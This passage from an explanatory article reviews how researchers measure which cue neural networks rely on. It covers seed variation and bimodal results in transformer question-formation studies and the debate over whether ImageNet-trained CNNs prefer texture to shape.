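| Individual scores | 70% in all ten runs | 100% in seven runs, 0% in three |
| Average | 70% | 70% |
| Median | 70% | 100% |
| Standard deviation | 0 points | 48 points |

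The networks in the middle column all use both cues. None of those in the last column does, so the 70% figure doesn't describe any of them. Anyone planning to use one of these networks would want to know that it may follow shape every time. That risk is uncertain, because seven runs out of ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Statisticians call a result with two such clusters bimodal, or two-peaked. A large standard deviation may hint at two peaks, but a plot with one dot per run shows them directly. An average would have made it easy to miss that maze agents with the same training chose differently between lines and gems.

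### Turning statements into questions

Several research groups have studied English question formation with nearly the same data and reached different conclusions. In this task, a network reads a statement and turns it into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The training examples fit both a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a structure rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary and is the correct rule in English.

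| Statement | Word-order rule | Structure rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The training questions are all like the top row, where the rules agree. The conflict set has 10,000 sentences like the bottom row. Researchers usually score only the first word of the answer. The two auxiliaries in a sentence always differ, so this word shows which one the network moved. A network that follows structure scores 100%, and one that follows word order scores 0%. There are four auxiliaries ("do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't"), so a network that picks one at random scores about 25%.

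Questions make up half of the 100,000 training examples. In the other half, a marker at the end of the statement signals that the network should copy it unchanged. McCoy, Frank and Linzen, who created the data, included statements like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" among those to copy, so that the network would at least have processed such sentences before the test.

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained transformers on this task with ten seeds and early stopping, which ends a run once performance on held-out examples of the familiar kind stops improving. The transformers did well on familiar sentences, but their median score on the conflict set was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds. Some older recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, did better, with a median of 32.9% for one type. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers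 prefer word order even more strongly than recurrent networks do.

Ten runs that agree closely are fairly good evidence about this training method. By the calculation above, probably no more than about a quarter of further runs would follow structure. But all ten runs used the same kind of training and the same stopping rule, so their agreement isn't evidence of what would happen if either changed.

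### Training for longer

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained their networks for 300,000 steps, continuing long after performance on familiar sentences had stopped improving. Early stopping would have ended training when the average score on the conflict set was below 40%. By the end, the average was close to 90%, and several runs were nearly perfect. This kind of delayed improvement on new cases is called "grokking".

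Longer training changed the conclusion from "transformers follow word order" to something like "transformers tend to follow word order first and structure later". Murty and colleagues attribute the earlier negative results to early stopping. Researchers usually stop early because further training seems pointless once the score on familiar data stops improving. In an ambiguous-cue experiment, that score stops improving as soon as the network has learned either rule, so researchers can't use it to tell whether the network's preference has settled.

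Depth also affected the results. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers, using ten seeds for each depth, and counted how many runs eventually passed 80%. Most runs at intermediate depths did, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. The average of nearly 90% comes from the best depth, so it somewhat overstates how well transformers perform in general.

Early stopping explains only part of the gap between the two studies. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) report in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* that Murty and colleagues' results averaged about 34% with early stopping and 92% after long training. Even 34% is far above the 0.03% that Petty and Frank found with the same kind of early stopping, so something besides training length must also have differed.

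### Predicting every word

One candidate is the training objective, or what the network has to predict. Petty and Frank used sequence-to-sequence training, in which the loss depends only on the words of the output. Murty and colleagues trained their networks as language models, which predict every word of the statement as well as the question. In an example with 21 words and symbols, the loss covers only the last 10 in sequence-to-sequence training, but all 21 in language modelling.

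*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives, with five seeds per objective and 300,000 steps per run. On question formation, the language models averaged about 75% on the conflict set, and some runs reached 100%. No run under the other four objectives reached 100% with the standard settings. A recurrent network also followed structure when trained as a language model, but not with sequence-to-sequence training.

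Long training is therefore not enough by itself. Training lengths are also hard to compare between studies. Ahuja and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, or 24 passes through the training data, whereas Petty and Frank allowed up to 100 passes with early stopping. Experimenters should report the number of passes and the stopping rule as well as the number of steps.

With only five seeds, the failures of the other objectives are less conclusive than they seem, because five failures out of five are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. The researchers found an exception when they varied the settings. In prefix language modelling, the network reads the statement as a language model does, but the loss counts only the output. With 12 layers, this averaged 60%, and three of the five runs were perfect. The other two must have scored close to 0%, since three perfect scores out of five are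 enough to give that average. The objective seems to change how likely a run is to end up following structure, but it does not fully determine the result.

Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules inside the same network. They took a language model after 15,000 training steps, when it scored 30% on the conflict set, and switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words. The network scored 100% with one set of heads switched off, and 0% with another, while still handling familiar sentences perfectly in the second case. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, which is evidence that it did not create the two rules itself. Both rules remained recoverable for most of the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the structural one. A conflict score taken partway through training may therefore measure only which rule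 is dominant at the time.

### Copied sentences that favour one rule

All the earlier studies in this sequence treated the training data as ambiguous, because every question in it fits both rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) kept the same questions but changed the copied statements, which are of two kinds. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait".

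They trained language models with 50 seeds for each version of the data. Every run was perfect on familiar questions.

| Statements to copy | Result on the conflict set |
|---|---|
| None | No run learned the structure rule |
| All right-branching | About 25%, as if guessing |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0%, so the networks followed word order |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | Much less use of structure than with no right-branching sentences |
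| All centre-embedded | A strong preference for structure |

The second and third rows differ by only 500 sentences out of 100,000 training examples. Removing those last 500 centre-embedded sentences made the networks stop following either rule, rather than follow word order more strongly, probably because the conflict sentences had become too unfamiliar. Reporting only that these networks "failed to use structure" would group together networks that had learned the word-order rule and networks that were guessing.

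Changing the balance between the two kinds of copied sentence was enough to move networks from using word order to using structure, although none of those sentences shows how to form a question. This is probably because a language model also has to predict the words of the statement. To predict "does" rather than "do" in "My walrus who the dogs do see does move", it must connect the verb to "walrus" and ignore the nearer noun, "dogs". Centre-embedded sentences like this one therefore reward a network for tracking structure. In right-branching sentences, each verb comes soon after its subject, so simple patterns of neighbouring words work well. This would also help explain why language modelling and sequence-to-sequence training gave different results, since only language modelling trains the network to predict the original statement.

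The "ambiguous" data was therefore not neutral between the rules, even though both rules give the right question 100% of the time, with or without the copied sentences. The copied sentences change how useful structure is to the network, and so how available it is. In the running example, the equivalent would be to train the same network to trace the outlines of some objects as well as to label red squares and blue circles. The tracing examples would have no labels, so colour and shape would still be equally predictive, but learning shape would help the network with the tracing.

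To check for this, an experimenter can keep the ambiguous examples fixed and vary the rest of the training data. Ahuja and colleagues removed the copied statements, which substantially lowered the use of structure in question formation. That test changes two things at once, because it also removes the network's only experience of sentences like those in the conflict set. Qin and colleagues instead replaced one kind of copied sentence with another, which keeps the amount of copying constant.

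The same approach works with natural text. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes two versions of Wikipedia text in each of English, German, Russian and Japanese. A program that analyses grammar separates sentences that favour structure from neutral ones that fit both kinds of rule. One version leaves out the sentences that favour structure, and the other includes some in place of neutral sentences, so both versions are the same length. The researchers can then attribute differences between the trained models to those sentences, as long as the program sorts accurately and the replacements don't also differ in some other important way.

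### Runs that do not settle

The mixture of copied sentences also affected how steady each run was. Qin and colleagues tested their networks every 2,000 steps and measured instability by the average change from one test to the next:

TV = (1/*T*) × Σ |*A*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁|

*A*ₜ is the score on the conflict set at test *t*, and *T* is the number of tests. A run of 300,000 steps has 150 tests. A run whose score rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a TV of 1/150, or about 0.007, while one whose score jumps between 20% and 80% at every test has a TV of about 0.6.

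More runs were unstable when the mixture contained substantial amounts of both kinds of sentence. Stable runs always ended with a score close to either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. Unstable runs ended in between, so their final scores depended partly on when training stopped. Performance on familiar questions was steady and nearly identical in every run, so it could not be used to identify the unstable ones.

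Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures among the copied sentences, all of which were centre-embedded. With fewer than five structures, the runs were stable but the models learned no general rule. They applied the structure rule to sentences built like the copied ones and guessed on the others. With about 5 to 20 structures, many runs were unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the structure rule. An experimenter who builds the training set from a handful of templates might therefore mistake the effect of similarity between the test sentences and those templates for a preference between the cues.

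The training curves for the original data show why more seeds can't make up for stopping too soon. Soon after the training loss levelled off, every run scored 0% on the conflict set. Some runs began to use structure only later, often with large swings in their scores. An experimenter who stopped at that early point would have found all 50 runs following word order and, by the formula above, would have put the share of exceptions at no more than 6%. That limit, though correct for networks stopped then, would have been far too low for networks trained longer.

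The experimenter should test the network at regular intervals, choose the stopping point in advance, and report the scores from every test. If a run swings between the two rules, an experimenter who chooses the stopping point after seeing the conflict scores could reach almost any conclusion.

### Two peaks in 80 runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained language models on question formation for 600,000 steps, with 80 seeds for each setting. When the share of centre-embedded sentences among the copies reached 10%, the average conflict score jumped from near 0% to about 80%. But the scores of individual runs formed two clear peaks, with some runs near 0% and others between 80% and 100%.

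The two peaks remained when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. Some networks followed word order even though the training data strongly favoured structure, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the copied sentences may not have been varied enough. The conclusion about transformers therefore changes again, and now concerns how often they learn a rule rather than which rule they learn.

Networks of different depths showed the two patterns that an average can hide. With 90% centre-embedded copies, three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The three-layer networks applied the structure rule inconsistently, whereas each six-layer network generally applied one rule throughout, but the rule differed between networks.

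The scoring method alone can produce two peaks, for example if small differences in a network's confidence tip nearly all its answers from wrong to right. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answers, which changes smoothly, and still found more than one peak. They also used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, and the departure was too large to put down to chance.

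Repeating a full training run 80 times is rarely practical with large models. Zhao and colleagues used a method that takes less compute on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public language model. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, each time continuing training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice data, the results again split into two groups: one almost never answered in the required format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. This shows that two-peaked results are not confined to tiny networks trained on artificial sentences. However, the experiment did not test two cues, and resetting the last layers captures only some of the variation that full retraining would.

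Runs can also split into more than two groups. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found the familiar two clusters among 79 question-formation networks. They also trained 270 networks to classify bracket strings. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or did neither. The conflict strings had equal numbers but were badly nested. Some networks classified these by count and others by nesting, but a third group seemed to use only the first bracket.

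That third group can't have used its rule on familiar strings, because the rule misclassifies half of the negative examples and all the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they had seen. All the networks in this group had one layer and were trained without weight decay. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, pushed networks with one or three layers towards counting but those with two layers towards nesting. An experimenter making a claim about transformers in general should therefore vary settings such as depth and weight decay as well as the seed.

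Properly nested brackets are always equal in number, so the conflict set in the bracket experiment can only contain strings with equal numbers of brackets that are not properly nested. A network that rejects strings by default could therefore appear to prefer nesting. The researchers found the separate cluster of first-bracket networks only because they compared the answers string by string instead of relying on each network's total score.

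### What still conflicts

The question-formation studies used similar data but differed in several ways at once.

| Study | What the loss counts | Layers | End of training | Runs | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and Frank | Output only | 3 | Early stopping | 10 | 0.03% (median) |
| Murty and colleagues | Every word | Best of 2 to 10 | Early stopping | 10 | About 34% |
| Murty and colleagues | Every word | Best of 2 to 10 | 300,000 steps | 10 | About 92% |
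| Ahuja and colleagues | Every word | 6 | 300,000 steps | 5 | About 75% |
| DuSell and Cotterell | Every word | 5 | Early stopping | 5 | 64.5% |

The last row is a problem for the view that early stopping hides the use of structure. DuSell and Cotterell mainly studied networks with an added memory for tracking nested phrases, but the figure in the table is for their ordinary transformers, which favoured structure on average even though training stopped early. The stopping rule may be part of the reason. DuSell and Cotterell ended a run when the loss on held-out sentences stopped improving, while Murty and colleagues considered stopping based on accuracy. Loss can keep improving after accuracy has reached its maximum, so the two rules may end training at different times. DuSell and Cotterell's transformers were also much smaller, with about 200,000 weights compared with 18 million in Ahuja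 and colleagues' experiments.

The disagreement may also be mostly due to chance. The five runs had a standard deviation of 25 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 33% to 96% for the average. This interval just includes the 34% from Murty and colleagues, which is also uncertain.

The preferred rule also depends on how much of the answer one scores. DuSell and Cotterell measured the probability their networks gave each possible answer. For the first word, the structure rule was ahead 64.5% to 35.5%. For the whole question, word order was ahead 11.2% to 0.5%, and the remaining 88% or so went to questions that neither rule would produce. The networks often began with the auxiliary that the structure rule predicts but didn't finish the question as that rule requires. First-word accuracy is a reasonable measure of which auxiliary the network moves first, but these results don't support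 the claim that it has learned the whole structure rule.

The effect of right-branching copies is also unsettled. Qin and colleagues found that making just 1% of the copied sentences right-branching sharply reduced the use of structure. Zhao and colleagues found an average score of about 80% even when 90% of the copied sentences were right-branching. Their networks trained for twice as long, which might explain the difference, but neither group set out to test that.

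One experiment could address most of these conflicts. It would train the same transformer with two objectives and two mixtures of copied sentences, using 50 seeds for each of the four combinations, or 200 runs in total. The experimenter could save each network at regular intervals and apply every stopping rule to the saved versions, so comparing the rules would require no further training. Scoring both the first word and the whole question would take almost no extra work.

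## A re-examined case: do image networks prefer texture to shape?

The best-known claim about cue preference in neural networks is that image networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or brickwork, while people rely on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) based this claim on a conflict test. Other groups have since repeated the test, changed its pictures or tried to replace it.

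### The cat with elephant skin

The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, bottle and truck. They collected 48 photographs of textures, three per class. The elephant textures were close-ups of skin, and the bottle textures were pictures crowded with bottles. They then used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make hybrids such as a cat with elephant skin. This gave 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. In 80 of them, both cues came from the same class, which left 1,200 images with conflicting cues.

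Four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, classified the images. They had already learned 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and the researchers grouped some of those labels into the 16 classes. Ten people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

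shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

In the natural photographs these networks learned from, shape and texture usually go together but not always, unlike the cues in the red squares and blue circles. A close-up can show a cat's fur without its outline, and an armchair can have almost any fabric. Nobody knows exactly how reliable each cue was, but texture must have predicted the label well. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. An ideal learner might therefore rely on texture to some extent, and a low shape score doesn't show how much of a network's reliance on texture goes beyond what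 the data justify.

The original experiment did better on some checks than on others.

| Check | Original experiment |
|---|---|
| Each cue usable alone | The networks recognised all the texture photographs. They did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings |
| Equal reliability in training | Unknown |
| Equal availability | The texture covered the background as well as the object |
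| Default answers | Each class supplied the shape as often as the texture, so a network that always answered "dog" would score 50% |
| Third cues | The textures brought their colours with them, and sometimes recognisable parts of objects |
| Repeated training | One trained copy of each network, although four designs agreed |

The first row doesn't show that the networks could recognise shape alone. The researchers kept only source photographs that all four networks classified correctly, which works as a control for texture. But a photograph of a cat contains fur as well as an outline, so a network could have classified it correctly without being able to recognise the outline alone. The poor results on silhouettes don't show that the networks were unable to recognise outlines, because they had never seen drawings like these and may have failed for that reason.

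A second experiment comes closer to a single-cue control for shape. The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures included the right label in its top five guesses 79.0% of the time, and its shape score on the conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture can evidently learn shape. But this network started from the ordinary ImageNet weights and was trained further, so we can't infer from its success how well the original network could have used shape.

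### Cropping away the outline

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) investigated which part of training produced the low scores. They first trained new networks on conflict images labelled by either shape or texture. The most useful set contained large letters made of small copies of another letter. Because both cues are letters, neither is harder in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so a general inability to learn shape can't explain the original result.

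Hermann and colleagues then compared training on random crops with training on the centre of each photograph. Standard ImageNet training rarely uses a whole photograph. Instead, the software takes a random crop covering 8% to 100% of the area and resizes it to a standard size. A small crop of a cat photograph keeps the fur but loses most of the outline, so random cropping makes shape less reliable during training, even though the stored images don't change.

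| Network | Shape score, random crops | Shape score, centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

Cropping explains only part of the preference, since all four networks still favoured texture without it. Other changes to the training pictures had larger effects. When the researchers combined bigger crops with random changes of colour, blur and noise, and trained for longer, ResNet-50 scored 62.2%, which means it now followed shape more often than texture. The network's design and the collection of photographs it learned from were the same as before. Its ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

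Evidence also suggests that the texture-following networks had information about shape that they didn't use. A simple classifier applied to the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 77.9% of the conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. Shape became harder to recover in later layers, which turn the network's description of the picture into a label. So the result looks more like a preference for texture than an inability to detect shape, at least for AlexNet.

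According to the appendix, AlexNet's original score of 42.9% came from one software version of the network, and Geirhos and colleagues later measured 25.3% with another. The gap of nearly 18 points is about twice the effect of cropping on AlexNet. Differences in cropping may account for some of the gap, but a single trained copy of a network is still a poor basis for ranking designs.

Geirhos and colleagues had also run a version of the test in which they told people to ignore the shape and name the texture. Hermann and colleagues calculated from those data that people named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, when guessing would give 6.25%. People kept naming the shape, which Geirhos and colleagues took as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore. It could equally mean that people couldn't recognise many of the textures, in which case the 95.9% is weak evidence of which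 of two usable cues they prefer. Style transfer may add to this problem, because it matches statistics inside an ImageNet-trained network and so produces textures that suit such networks but may not suit human eyes.

### A white background

Psychologists usually test shape preference in children by showing a new object, giving it a made-up name such as "dax", and asking which of two other objects is also a dax. One has the same shape as the first object and the other has the same texture. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, adapted this test for networks. They fed the network a picture of each object separately and recorded the activity in its second-to-last layer. They counted a shape choice when the activity for the first object was closer to the activity for the shape match than to the activity for the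 texture match.

They thought that the original images gave texture an unfair advantage by spreading it over the background, which doesn't happen with real objects. So they faded the background to white in six steps and tested 33,600 sets of three pictures at each step. With the full background, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape only 2% of the time, an even stronger texture preference than in the original study. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. Several other networks, including CLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, chose shape 70–80% of the time. One ResNet-50 trained without labels chose it close to 100% of the time.

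The change of scoring method is probably not the reason, because the researchers found a very similar pattern when they repeated this experiment on the label-trained networks with the original classification method. The background made the difference, but fading it both reduces the texture in the picture and gives the object a sharp edge. One would expect such a shift from Wolff and Wolff's finding that size can reverse a preference.

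An untrained ResNet-50 also appeared to prefer shape, which makes the result suspect. This was probably because the two pictures in a shape match always came from the same photograph, so their outlines covered the same pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions and shrank them to as little as 20% of their original size. All the networks still chose shape more often than not, so overlapping pixels can't be the whole explanation.

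The last experiment combined 16 simple shapes with 16 textures unrelated to ImageNet classes. These images were the closest to what children see, and they gave the weakest support for a shape preference. Most networks chose shape less often as the objects grew, and some preferred texture at the largest sizes. When the objects were in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose shape near 50% of the time, as it should, and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose it more often. Training therefore made the network more sensitive to shape, whatever its final preference.

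A white background alone doesn't guarantee a shape preference. Geirhos and colleagues had already cut silhouettes out of texture photographs and placed them on white, and the networks still favoured texture, though less strongly. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that this erases everything inside the object's outline. A cat loses its eyes and the edges of its legs, and the texture that replaces them may contain recognisable parts of another object. Both sets of pictures have white backgrounds, but they differ in how much of the cat's shape they keep inside its outline.

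### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, replaced conflict images with 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 classes. They objected to the textured background in the conflict images, to the colours and bits of shape that came with each texture, and to the icons that people clicked on, which showed outlines and may have encouraged shape answers. In the photographs, they damaged one cue at a time. The more accuracy a network loses, the more it relies on the damaged cue.

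The researchers cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to damage global shape. They used a 6-by-6 grid to damage local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of words. The figures below are accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

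| | Global shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. When a ResNet-50 was tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, damaging local shape did more harm than reducing texture in 88.0% of the classes, so a few unusual classes do not explain the reliance on local shape.

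The comparison was unfair because shuffling removed more shape than smoothing removed texture. By the researchers' own measures, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape information and all of the texture, while smoothing left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Blurring the pictures more strongly cut texture to 35%, but it also cut shape to 66%, so a larger drop in accuracy would be hard to attribute to texture.

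Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. To measure their effect, the researchers drew only the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with the pieces shuffled. With a 4-by-4 grid, it kept 81% and 55%. The false edges therefore account for much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. The pieces of a 6-by-6 grid are also only about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them must break up any coarse texture along with the shape.

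Even with perfect removal, suppression and conflict would measure different things. Suppose three networks have learned to tell red squares from blue circles.

| How the network decides | Conflict answers matching colour | Accuracy on grey shapes | Accuracy on coloured blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Colour, or shape if there is no colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape, or colour if there is no shape | 0% | 100% | 100% |

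Suppression shows whether a network can do without a cue, while a conflict test shows which cue the network follows when both are present. The first two networks therefore give the same result in a conflict test, and the last two give the same result under suppression.

ResNet-50's results on the two tests therefore contradict each other less than the two papers' titles suggest. A network that follows texture when the cues conflict can still recognise a smoothed cat by its outline, so ResNet-50 can keep 79.5% of its accuracy without much texture and still have a shape score of 22%. The 27.6% on shuffled photographs is a greater problem for the original interpretation. Those photographs kept their fine texture, and if fine texture were enough for recognition, ResNet-50 should have recognised far more of them, even allowing for the false edges.

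The human figures are another reason not to equate a loss of accuracy with preference. People lost less accuracy than a basic ResNet-50 when local shape was disrupted. This seems more likely to be because they are better at recognising damaged pictures than because they depend less on local shape, and Burgert and colleagues describe them as more robust.

### What the ratio and the short label list hide

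The dispute so far rests on the assumption that the original images contain two recognisable cues. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They recorded how often, on average, the convolutional networks in their comparison had a first choice among all 1,000 ImageNet labels that matched the shape or the texture. They also asked people to name both cues, and did the same with a new set of images that each contain only one cue.

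| | Original: shape | Original: texture | New: shape | New: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, correct | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |
| People, correct | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Agreement between people | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The last row gives Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if everyone always gives the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. With answers spread evenly over 16 classes, a kappa of 0.29 means that two people name the same texture for only about a third of the images. Results improved in the new set partly because people no longer had to separate a texture from a competing shape, which made the task easier. Still, 42% is far better than the 14.2% in the original laboratory test. Kim and colleagues had shown their participants examples of each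 class beforehand, which may have helped.

For about three quarters of the original images, the networks' first answer was neither the shape nor the texture. The shape score leaves those images out, so networks that perform very differently can get the same score. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% scores 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that gets the shape right on 80% and the texture on 20% also scores 80%, although it recognises one of the cues in every image and the first network does so in only one image out of ten.

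A ratio can also rise when a network gets no better at recognising shape. Hermann and colleagues report one such case, a ResNet-50 that learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated before it learned the ImageNet labels. Its shape score was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But it named the shape almost equally often (14.2% against 13.5%), and its score was higher almost entirely because it named the texture less often (29.8% against 48.2%). By contrast, the network trained on heavily altered pictures named the shape in 38.3% of images, up from 11.7%, so its higher score does reflect more use of shape.

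The score still describes which cue a network follows when it follows one of them, and it doesn't penalise a network for being weak in general. But a reader can't interpret it without the two rates used to calculate it.

Limiting the labels to 16 classes can also make a network appear to choose shape or texture when its first choice matches neither. Suppose its first three choices for an image with a cat's shape and a dog's texture are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order. Rabbit isn't one of the 16 classes, so the scoring skips it and records "cat" as a shape answer. Kim and colleagues found that limiting the labels in this way raised correct answers from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

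A reasonable defence of the short list is that people had only 16 icons to choose from, so it gave the networks the same choices. The list also seems to affect the ratio less than the separate rates. Across the 14 convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues scored under both methods, the shape score averages 17% with all 1,000 labels and 19% with the short list. ResNet-50's score rises only from 19% to 22%. (Rates of 20% and 30% would imply a score of about 40%, so the researchers may have calculated those averages differently.) Limiting the labels makes the networks look better at recognising both cues, but it did not create the preference for texture.

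### The new images also involve choices

The new set, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and appear as white outlines on black. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as the strawberry, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. Kim and colleagues score each answer as 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all 1,000 labels, instead of counting correct answers. The score is 0.5 if the correct label is ranked second and 0.01 if it is ranked hundredth. The average score on the shape images measures sensitivity to shape, and the average on the texture images measures sensitivity to texture.

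An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so by this measure it has no preference. But no image in the set contains both cues. The two scores come from separate tests on different classes, so their ratio compares how well a network recognizes outlines of objects such as hourglasses with how well it recognizes patches of texture such as strawberry. A network could do equally well on both tests and still follow texture whenever the two cues conflicted.

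The results also depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues tried classes with less distinctive shapes and textures, training methods meant to encourage shape no longer produced a significant increase in shape preference. They take this as a reason to exclude such classes, since we can learn little about preference from a cue that networks can't recognise. That is sensible, but it limits the results to classes chosen for being easy to recognise by one cue. The researchers also judged the set of classes partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, so it can't independently support those expectations.

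The two kinds of test can give very different results after adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its pictures. The strongest version of this training raises ResNet-50's shape score on the original images from 22% to 74%. On the new images, it lowers the network's sensitivity to shape from 0.563 to 0.429 and to texture from 0.568 to 0.503. Kim and colleagues had expected the training to favour neither cue, and they blame the rise in shape score on a fault in the original test. But both results could be correct, because the network may have become worse at reading plain outlines yet more likely to follow shape when texture contradicts it.

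### What survives of the original claim

The finding has held up well on the original images. Standard ResNet-50s follow texture about four times as often as shape, whether scored with 16 classes or 1,000 labels, and Hermann et al., Tartaglini et al. and Kim et al. all reproduced the direction of the result. The finding applies to networks with ordinary ImageNet training, tested on pictures covered in texture from edge to edge.

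The preference for texture does not extend to all image networks or to every way of drawing the two cues. ResNet-50 favoured shape when it was trained differently. It also did so without retraining when the images had a white background, though only narrowly. Burgert and colleagues direct much of their criticism at the idea that convolutional networks have a built-in texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues had already rejected that idea and attributed the preference to the ImageNet photographs. The cropping experiment partly supports their explanation, but indicates that the way the photographs are presented during training also matters.

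The difference between people and networks is probably real but smaller than the measured 95.9% against 22.1%, because people recognised the textures poorly. A fairer comparison would use conflict images whose shapes and textures both people and networks can name when asked.

It is still unclear whether these networks favour texture more than their training data justify. To find out, an experimenter would need to control how often shape and texture each match the label in the training set, and avoid random cropping, which makes shape less reliable. The experimenter could then test the same networks on conflict images with several strengths of background texture, and report the shape and texture rates separately at each strength.
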